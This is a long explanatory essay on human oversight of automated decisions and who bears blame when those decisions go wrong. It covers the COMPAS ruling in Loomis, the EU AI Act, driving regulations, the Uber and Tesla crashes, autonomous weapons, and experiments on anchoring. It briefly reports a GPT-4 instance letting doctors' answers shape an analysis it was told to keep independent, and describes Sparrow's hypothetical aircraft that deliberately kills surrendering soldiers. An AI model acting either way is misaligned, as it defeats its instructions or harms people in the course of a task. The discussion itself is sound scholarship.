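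The United States proposed that the experts work for five years on a non-binding instrument. It made its case in a working paper, summarised by Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying Newsweek. The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that countries can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes. It also argues that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, creating separate legal regimes. It adds that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are by nature indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly.

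Supporters of a treaty reply that countries have had more than ten years to clarify the issues. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They argued that armed forces are already testing and using such weapons, and that rules will be harder to agree on once their military use is routine. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Some supporters also consider it wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is.

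Part of the disagreement is about which consequences to count. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish the effects of autonomous weapons on a particular battlefield from their wider effects, such as an arms race, their spread to terrorists and oppressive governments, and fighting that moves too fast for people to control. The American argument about civilian risk concerns battlefield effects, so it could be correct for a particular weapon without addressing the wider risks.

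The American argument for flexible rules has some force because the basic terms are still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A detailed treaty could lock in a definition that soon becomes outdated. But flexible rules are of little use if governments ignore them, and a government that breaks a non-binding rule has broken no law. Supporters could avoid the need for consensus by taking the treaty to the UN General Assembly, an alternative A News mentions. The treaty might then bind about a hundred countries but none of the powers that opposed it.

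Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the strike on Minab, because people approved the target. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and software that proposes targets to an officer is generally outside that definition.

### What the law asks of judges

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk, and the judge cited it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score because its method was a trade secret, that it described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

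In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the score, but it must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how long the sentence is. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. And any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge of five things:

- The method is secret, so nobody can tell how the tool weighs the facts.
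- The scores are based on data about groups and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

A judge may find these limits hard to follow. Suppose a high score raises the sentence she first thinks is right from three years to four. She can sincerely give other reasons for four years, and neither she nor an appeal court can easily tell that the score made the difference. The warnings give her reasons to be cautious but don't specify how far to adjust. One member of the court, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS and that the lawyers could answer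 few of its questions about how the tool worked.

The European Union puts more of the duty on the companies that make the software and the institutions that use it. Its AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

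- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

A separate article of the EU AI Act requires the institution that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as in courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act excludes military systems and leaves the requirements for cars mainly to vehicle law.

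Together these rules cover most of what an overseer needs, including the power to overrule the system. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest, because Skitka's students knew their aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also sets no performance standard for overseers, so a court could give its judges training and authority without finding out whether they catch the software's mistakes.

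### What the rules ask of drivers

Two United Nations regulations set out what a car and its driver must do when automation is in use. They apply in countries that have adopted them, including most of Europe but not the United States.

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and since 2023 it has covered speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay in the seat, belted and able to take over. The car has to check this through signs such as eye or head movements or use of the controls. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request that grows more insistent, and if she doesn't respond, it must stop. Except in a severe failure, it has to give her at least ten seconds to respond before it begins stopping.

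Earlier reviews considered ten seconds enough for a fully distracted driver to respond. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in that time, so the system must either detect the problem early or handle it until the driver responds. The regulation therefore requires something that most drivers can probably do, and it provides for those who don't.

Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible for driving and must supervise the car throughout. The car must monitor her attention, warn her within seconds if she seems inattentive, and eventually stop if she doesn't respond. Manufacturers must not describe a system in a way that misleads drivers about its abilities. That rule would be relevant to public statements like those NHTSA has asked Tesla about.

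In 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a driver-assistance system. Anyone who uses it in the Netherlands is still legally the driver and has to keep watching the traffic, ready to intervene at once. The approval therefore relies on drivers to stay attentive, which people find hardest when the car rarely needs them, and cameras can enforce only part of that duty.

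### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 risk-prediction experiment with Chen, argues that most rules of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that a person be able to override the software, and some require the person's involvement to be meaningful. Green first argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and apply scores unevenly by race, and explanations of the software's output don't reliably help.

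He also claims that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An official who would never let a faulty tool decide alone may approve it because a person will review the results. If that person catches few of the errors, the official has approved a faulty tool because of a safeguard that does little. *Loomis* fits this pattern, since the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but still allowed its use, largely because a judge would make the final decision.

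Suppose a government will accept a tool only if at most 5% of final decisions are wrong, and the tool alone gets 10% wrong. Officials approve it because they assume that reviewers will correct half of the errors and make no new ones, which would bring the error rate down to 5%. But the reviewers actually correct only a fifth of the errors, and they overturn 2% of the right answers. The final error rate is 8% plus 1.8%, or 9.8%, almost twice the limit.

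Green also warns that these policies let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the workers who use the tool. He would make agencies show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the form of human oversight they propose. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He isn't proposing to remove the workers and let the software decide.

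### How far the objection goes

Green's first claim is too broad if it means that people can never oversee software well. The endoscopists described earlier and a few of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on their software. Oversight can therefore work for some people and tasks, though in the same research it often failed. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence about the particular task, not proof that people are good overseers in general.

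Defenders of oversight can also say that many failures come from poor conditions. Reviewers who have seconds for each case, no training and no feedback on their mistakes will do badly, but an institution can change all of these conditions. It can also test reviewers by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, Directive 3000.09 already requires a demonstration that operators can exercise judgment, which is closer to Green's proposal than anything in *Loomis*. However, the Pentagon itself judges the demonstration, and the public can't see what counts as passing.

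Training and resources help less when the difficulty lies in the job itself. A court can give a judge another hour with a file, but a carmaker can't give a driver another ten seconds before a collision the car's system didn't predict. On this point, Green's argument applies more strongly to Regulation 171 than to Regulation 157, although he was writing about governments, not cars.

Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to require a person, since a defendant may also have a right to a human hearing. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that software trained on past rulings would tend to repeat them, whereas judges can change the law as society's moral views change. These are good reasons to have human judges, but they don't justify giving those judges an inaccurate tool. They also matter little for cars, because driving doesn't involve deciding anyone's legal case.

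Oversight for these other purposes also requires people with real power and enough time. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends hasn't heard the defendant, and an officer who clicks "accept" without knowing why hasn't made a moral decision about the target. So an institution that defends oversight on grounds other than accuracy still has to show that its people can do this job, for example by checking whether judges ever change their minds after hearing a defendant.

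## Who is responsible when the joint decision causes harm?

When a person and a machine cause harm together, "responsible" can mean three things. Someone is causally responsible if the harm would not have happened without what they did. They are morally responsible if it is fair to blame them, which usually requires that they knew what they were doing and had some control over it. They are legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay.

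A person can be responsible in one of these senses without the others. A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a cyclist has caused the injury, but it would be unfair to blame him. An employer may have to pay for a crash its driver caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A judge who carelessly relies on a bad risk score deserves some blame, but in the United States, a defendant she jails can't sue her for it.

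### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody had the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create such gaps. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
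3. A machine that keeps learning while people use it changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody can fairly take responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias points out that a system that learns this way has to make mistakes.

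The third step doesn't fit most of the systems described so far. The Public Safety Assessment is a fixed table of points, and a driver-assistance system mostly changes when its maker sends out an update. Software built on neural networks can still surprise its makers, but they can test a fixed version before anyone relies on it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

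Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. He then argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't control the choices of a system that learns, just as parents don't control their grown-up children. The commander has less control the more the weapon decides for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

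He was writing about future weapons. He thought those that existed in 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He also thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for some time. But he noticed that a version of it remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display where software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible for the death. An officer who reviews targets proposed by software is in a similar position.

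### People who accept the risk

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think this comparison counts against his argument. The adults who arm children and send them to fight are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive.

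This reply doesn't require anyone to predict a particular mistake. Suppose tests show that targeting software is wrong once in 50 cases, and a commander uses it for 1,000 strikes without further checks. He can't know which strikes will go wrong, but he can expect about 20 errors and decide whether the operation is worth that. The engineers who reported the error rate and the ministry that bought the software also knew about the risk.

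It is less clear how far responsibility extends to the people who wrote the software. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on criminal law, would hold programmers responsible only for risks that they could understand and foresee and that it was their job to deal with. By that standard, a badly designed object-recognition algorithm could make a programmer liable, but a confusing dashboard or training data that someone else mislabelled probably wouldn't.

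Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. In their example, engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", a degree of reliability that balances the cost of making it stronger against the harm if it fails. If the bridge met a reasonable standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is at fault for the deaths. For some products, a single failure can't show whether the product met its standard. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, one patient hallucinating doesn't show that the drug exceeds that limit.

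On their view, the moral test of a weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, so whoever sets the tolerance level has a great deal of responsibility. Civilians near a target have no say in that level and usually get no benefit from the strike. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't specify a level. Even critics of these weapons accept that the level can't be zero. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a group of academics who campaign for controls on military robots, says that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters can't reasonably demand perfect machines, since humans aren't perfect either.

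Sparrow answers that blaming the commander punishes him for something he didn't control. Sparrow is partly right. A commander who uses an unreliable weapon is to blame for taking an unreasonable risk, which is usually less serious than ordering the killing of people who have surrendered. In Sparrow's example, then, people can be responsible for using the aircraft even though nobody is guilty of the crime a human pilot would have committed.

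### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

In the cases that have reached the courts, the opposite problem has been at least as common. The person who happened to be closest takes the blame and becomes the moral crumple zone mentioned earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

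Her examples include the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The table shows the last six seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's 2019 report and Chiodo and colleagues' summary of it.

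| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Starts to slow down and sounds its first alert | Has almost no time to react |
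| 0.02 | Still moving at almost 40 mph | Takes the wheel |

Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

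The operator still made a difference. Herzberg was more than 100 metres away when the car first detected her. At 44 mph, a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 80 metres to stop. It was dark, so a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. (Police said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.)

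The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation causes. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber expected operators to keep their hands just off the wheel and a foot above the brake for hours at a time. Before the crash, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without needing anything from Vasquez. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

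In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that civil liability also fell on Vasquez and that the law didn't hold Uber accountable in any way. But no court ruled on whether the company's decisions were unlawful.

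Elish's idea applies even when the operator is at fault. Vasquez was paid to watch the road and didn't. The objection is that prosecutors charged only her, although the NTSB described several decisions by other people that had made a lapse likely and its consequences worse.

### How people divide the blame

Prosecutors and jurors may share a general tendency to look first at the human when assigning blame. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave people short descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver that could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the second driver wrongly took over from a main driver who was making no mistake. In others, the second driver failed to correct the main driver's mistake.

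When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine. This second finding matters most for supervised driving, where a serious crash often involves a system that failed and a person who didn't correct it. Awad and colleagues concluded that leaving safety standards to juries could result in too little blame for faulty software.

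Beckers and colleagues (2022) then tested whether people blame drivers less because supervising automation is hard. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This comes close to demonstrating the moral crumple zone experimentally.

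Peng Liu and Yong Du, however, found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. Their finding concerns crashes where only one was at fault, so it needn't conflict with the pattern Awad and colleagues found when both were. All of these experiments used written scenarios, and survey respondents spend a few minutes on a case, whereas jurors may hear weeks of evidence from engineers and see the company's internal documents.

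### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured. According to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, McGee had been pressing the accelerator to go faster than the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking.

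Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla usually defended such cases by blaming the driver. This worked in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking. But in *Benavides*, for the first time, the victim was a third party, and a bystander can't have misused the car or agreed to its risks.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. The sums then work out as follows:

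- The full compensation is $129 million.
- Tesla's 33% share is $42.57 million.
- The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and which nobody reduces by the share of fault.
- Tesla therefore owes about $242.6 million.

McGee's share would be $86.43 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of fault, so the plaintiffs can't collect McGee's part from Tesla. He had already settled with them. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

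The plaintiffs said that the car let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, had no camera checking that the driver was watching the road, and didn't brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake. In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find both that McGee was misled and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

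Tesla blames McGee entirely. Four business groups support it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee overrode the system by steering and accelerating, and that no ordinary buyer in 2019 would have expected the car to take control back from him. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, and the groups say the three safeguards were not widely available then. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. They also see no point in requiring a warning that distracted driving is dangerous, since everyone knows that.

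Whether Tesla's design was defective depends largely on which of Florida's two legal tests one applies. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect, which helps Tesla because few cars had these safeguards. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the maker left out a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Two of the three safeguards were feasible, because General Motors had been selling its Super Cruise system since 2017, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways.

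The plaintiffs' weakest point is causation. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee might still have dropped his phone and reached for it. Their case depends on showing that he took his eyes off the road because he thought the car was monitoring it. His testimony supports this, but it also made him look less reckless.

Opponents of the verdict attack the punitive damages separately. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to punish Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company's share of the fault doesn't determine how serious its misconduct was. A company could be a third responsible for a death because it knowingly hid a danger. The business groups make the more specific argument that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a manufacturer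 whose product met all the industry's standards.

The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but about 1.6 times the full $129 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or, if it won't, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share, Electrek reports. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

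The two sides also disagree about how such verdicts affect safety. The business groups call the verdict an "innovation tax" and predict that companies will drop useful features to avoid lawsuits. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A carmaker that fears such a verdict could add a camera or leave out the driver assistance altogether, and one case can't show which response is more common.

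Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On November 9, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. The appeal was still pending later that month. Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the jury's decision (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*).

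The jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which fits the finding that people blame the human more when both human and machine are at fault. But punitive damages raised the amount Tesla owed far above what its share of the blame alone would have required.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A Florida jury divided the blame six years after the crash, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of it in advance. The government may authorise a self-driving feature that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge her with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving.

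A company must take responsibility for each authorised feature. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its senior managers may also face criminal charges if they withhold safety information or give false information. Under an earlier law, from 2018, victims don't have to prove that the software was defective to be compensated. The insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

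The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance. She must also take over when the car signals her to. If the time for responding runs out, she becomes legally responsible for the driving again, even if she has not taken the wheel. Her protection therefore depends on how long she has to respond and how noticeable the signal is.

The Act wouldn't have helped McGee or Vasquez. It protects people in cars that don't need watching, and anyone supervising a Level 2 system or an unauthorised test car still counts as the driver. It does restrict marketing that might make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints about Autopilot. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will divide responsibility after a real crash.

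### Judges who can't be sued

American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages over their judicial decisions, even careless or malicious ones. The usual justification is that a judge who feared being sued would decide cases to protect herself. Defendants can appeal instead, but an appeal may come too late for someone who has already spent three weeks in jail before trial. An appeal court also can't easily tell whether a risk score changed a sentence, and the secrecy of tools like COMPAS makes this harder.

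In Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault*, Nicolas Economou, who runs a legal technology company, doubts that the judge in *Loomis* was competent to assess the COMPAS score. He asks whether people who don't know enough to use a tool properly should be accountable for its errors. Ignorance is a weak excuse for a judge, since she can usually give the score no weight, but it is a better one if the law requires her to consider the score and nobody has told her how often it is wrong.

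Suing the tool's developer may not work either. After a man on pretrial release in New Jersey was accused of killing Christian Rodgers in 2017, Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 2020 because the assessment wasn't a "product" under the state's liability law, a defence that a carmaker such as Tesla doesn't have.

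Together, these rules mean that a risk score can contribute to a serious mistake without anyone being legally liable for it. Voters can remove an elected judge, but mostly for mistaken releases, because those are the only errors they are likely to hear about.

### Commanders, intent and the state

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if troops under his control commit crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which an autonomous weapon can't do because a crime requires a guilty state of mind. The doctrine therefore applies awkwardly to Sparrow's aircraft, although it still covers a commander whose staff misuse such a weapon.

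A commander can also be guilty because of his own order, depending on his state of mind. Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a school that an out-of-date list describes as a headquarters. The first knows it is a school and commits a war crime. The second suspects it may be a school and doesn't check. He is reckless, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The third has no reason to doubt the list and isn't guilty. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab falls into the second, disputed category.

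Software could put more officers in the third officer's position. If it presents every target in the same tidy format, with a location and a priority, an officer has less reason to suspect that anything is wrong. His ignorance would then be genuine, and the people who designed the display or maintained the data would be the ones who could have prevented it.

States are easier to hold responsible in principle. Since 1907, international law has made a state answerable for violations of the laws of war by its armed forces, without requiring proof of an individual's intent. In practice, victims can rarely force a foreign state to pay, because national courts usually treat it as immune. Eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families, without accepting legal liability. The Pentagon disciplined nobody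 for the 2021 drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul, after an Air Force investigator found a series of mistakes but no violation of the law.

In American courts, a military contractor that supplies software generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about.

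### Matching blame to power

Chiodo and colleagues think the law should look more closely at what each arrangement lets the person do. In their classification, described earlier, the Uber operator falls into the weakest category, trivial monitoring, where the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. The fit is slightly odd because a driver can also take the wheel and steer, but she had little control over how the software chose its actions. They oppose putting all the blame on a person in that position unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they think designers have a responsibility to build in safeguards against such behaviour.

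Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off that they consider unavoidable. When a person only approves a finished result, it is easy to tell who approved it but hard to see how the machine arrived at it. When person and machine exchange many questions and answers, the record shows more of the reasoning, but it becomes hard to tell which step caused the harm. However, the clarity of the first case can be misleading, because a signature shows who approved a strike but not whether that person had any real chance of spotting the mistake.

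A European case on credit scores shows that courts can treat a system's output as a decision in its own right, even when people make the final decision. A German company, SCHUFA, calculated the scores, and banks decided whether to grant loans. In 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid the legal limits on automated decisions by arguing that the bank's staff made the final decision.

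One could divide responsibility by asking which errors each party could have prevented. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer with five seconds per target catches 10 of the errors. She would have caught 20 in the same time if she had paid full attention, and 60 if she had also had two minutes per target. Of the 90 errors she missed, then, 10 are due to her inattention and 40 to whoever set the pace. No reviewer would have caught the other 40, so they are the responsibility of the people who built the software or chose to use it, if anyone is to blame for them. The reviewer is therefore responsible for about 11% of the missed errors, although she approved all 90.

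It may be impossible to tell which of these groups a single wrong strike belongs to. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a model from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after breathing asbestos at several workplaces. Nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer pay in proportion to how much it had contributed to the risk. An employer responsible for ten of a worker's fifteen years of equal exposure would pay two-thirds of the compensation.

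Under that rule, workers would have lost part of their compensation if some of their former employers had gone out of business. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months, so that a worker could claim the whole amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the rest. The same approach would suit harm from joint decisions. The institution that set up the arrangement could compensate the victims in full and then recover part of the cost from the software's maker. To divide the cost fairly, the institution would need to know how many errors its reviewers catch under different conditions, which it can learn only by testing them.

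## Which designs make the human check work?

An institution can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing unmarked cases with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports have done this for years, using software that adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she found them.

Suppose an office plants 20 errors among 1,000 proposals and its reviewers catch 12. They caught 60%, but with so few tests their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the office plants 100 errors and they catch 60, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The office can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and correctly reject 45 other proposals, there were probably about 75 real errors, of which they missed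 about 30.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Catching a bus labelled as a tank doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a label that went out of date ten years ago. The office also needs test cases that are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Twenty planted errors add only 2% to the workload, but the office must remove them before anyone acts on them. Reviewers who know about the tests may also mistake a real anomaly for a test.

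### Asking for the person's judgement first

To limit anchoring, designers can have people record their own answers before they see the AI's. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary swayed people's ratings more when they read it before other customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either order. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts' final estimates were about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure.

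Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to a courtroom in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave 150 people in Spain three invented criminal cases with witness testimony and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. In the last case, an AI assessment scripted by the researchers contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

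But the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, and only 43% ended up with the right answer. This was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the AI's assessment from the start. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Few people accepted the AI's errors outright, with 17% doing so in the first experiment, while 45% chose "medium".

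Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest letting the person decide first, using the machine for a second opinion, and sending disagreements to a third party. In their first experiment, this would have sent at least two-thirds of the AI's errors to the third party. If participants' mistakes in different cases were independent, it would also have sent roughly four in ten of the cases the AI got right, because these lay participants often misjudged them. Judges would presumably disagree with a correct assessment less often, but the third party would still need time to review the disagreements.

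Answering before consulting the AI is less useful when the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI from the start and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% using ordinary resources, then consulted the AI, revised their answers and scored 82%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), so staying close to its answer usually helped.

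Doctors who answered first took slightly longer per case, 688 seconds compared with 631 for the others. The gap grew to 92 seconds, and became statistically significant, when the analysis left out doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per case would add nearly 26 hours over 1,000 cases. However, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) found that asking for a provisional decision did not lengthen a radiology task.

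Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, was influenced by the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to ignore them at that stage. The two opinions are independent only if the software finishes its analysis before it receives the person's.

### Forcing people to think

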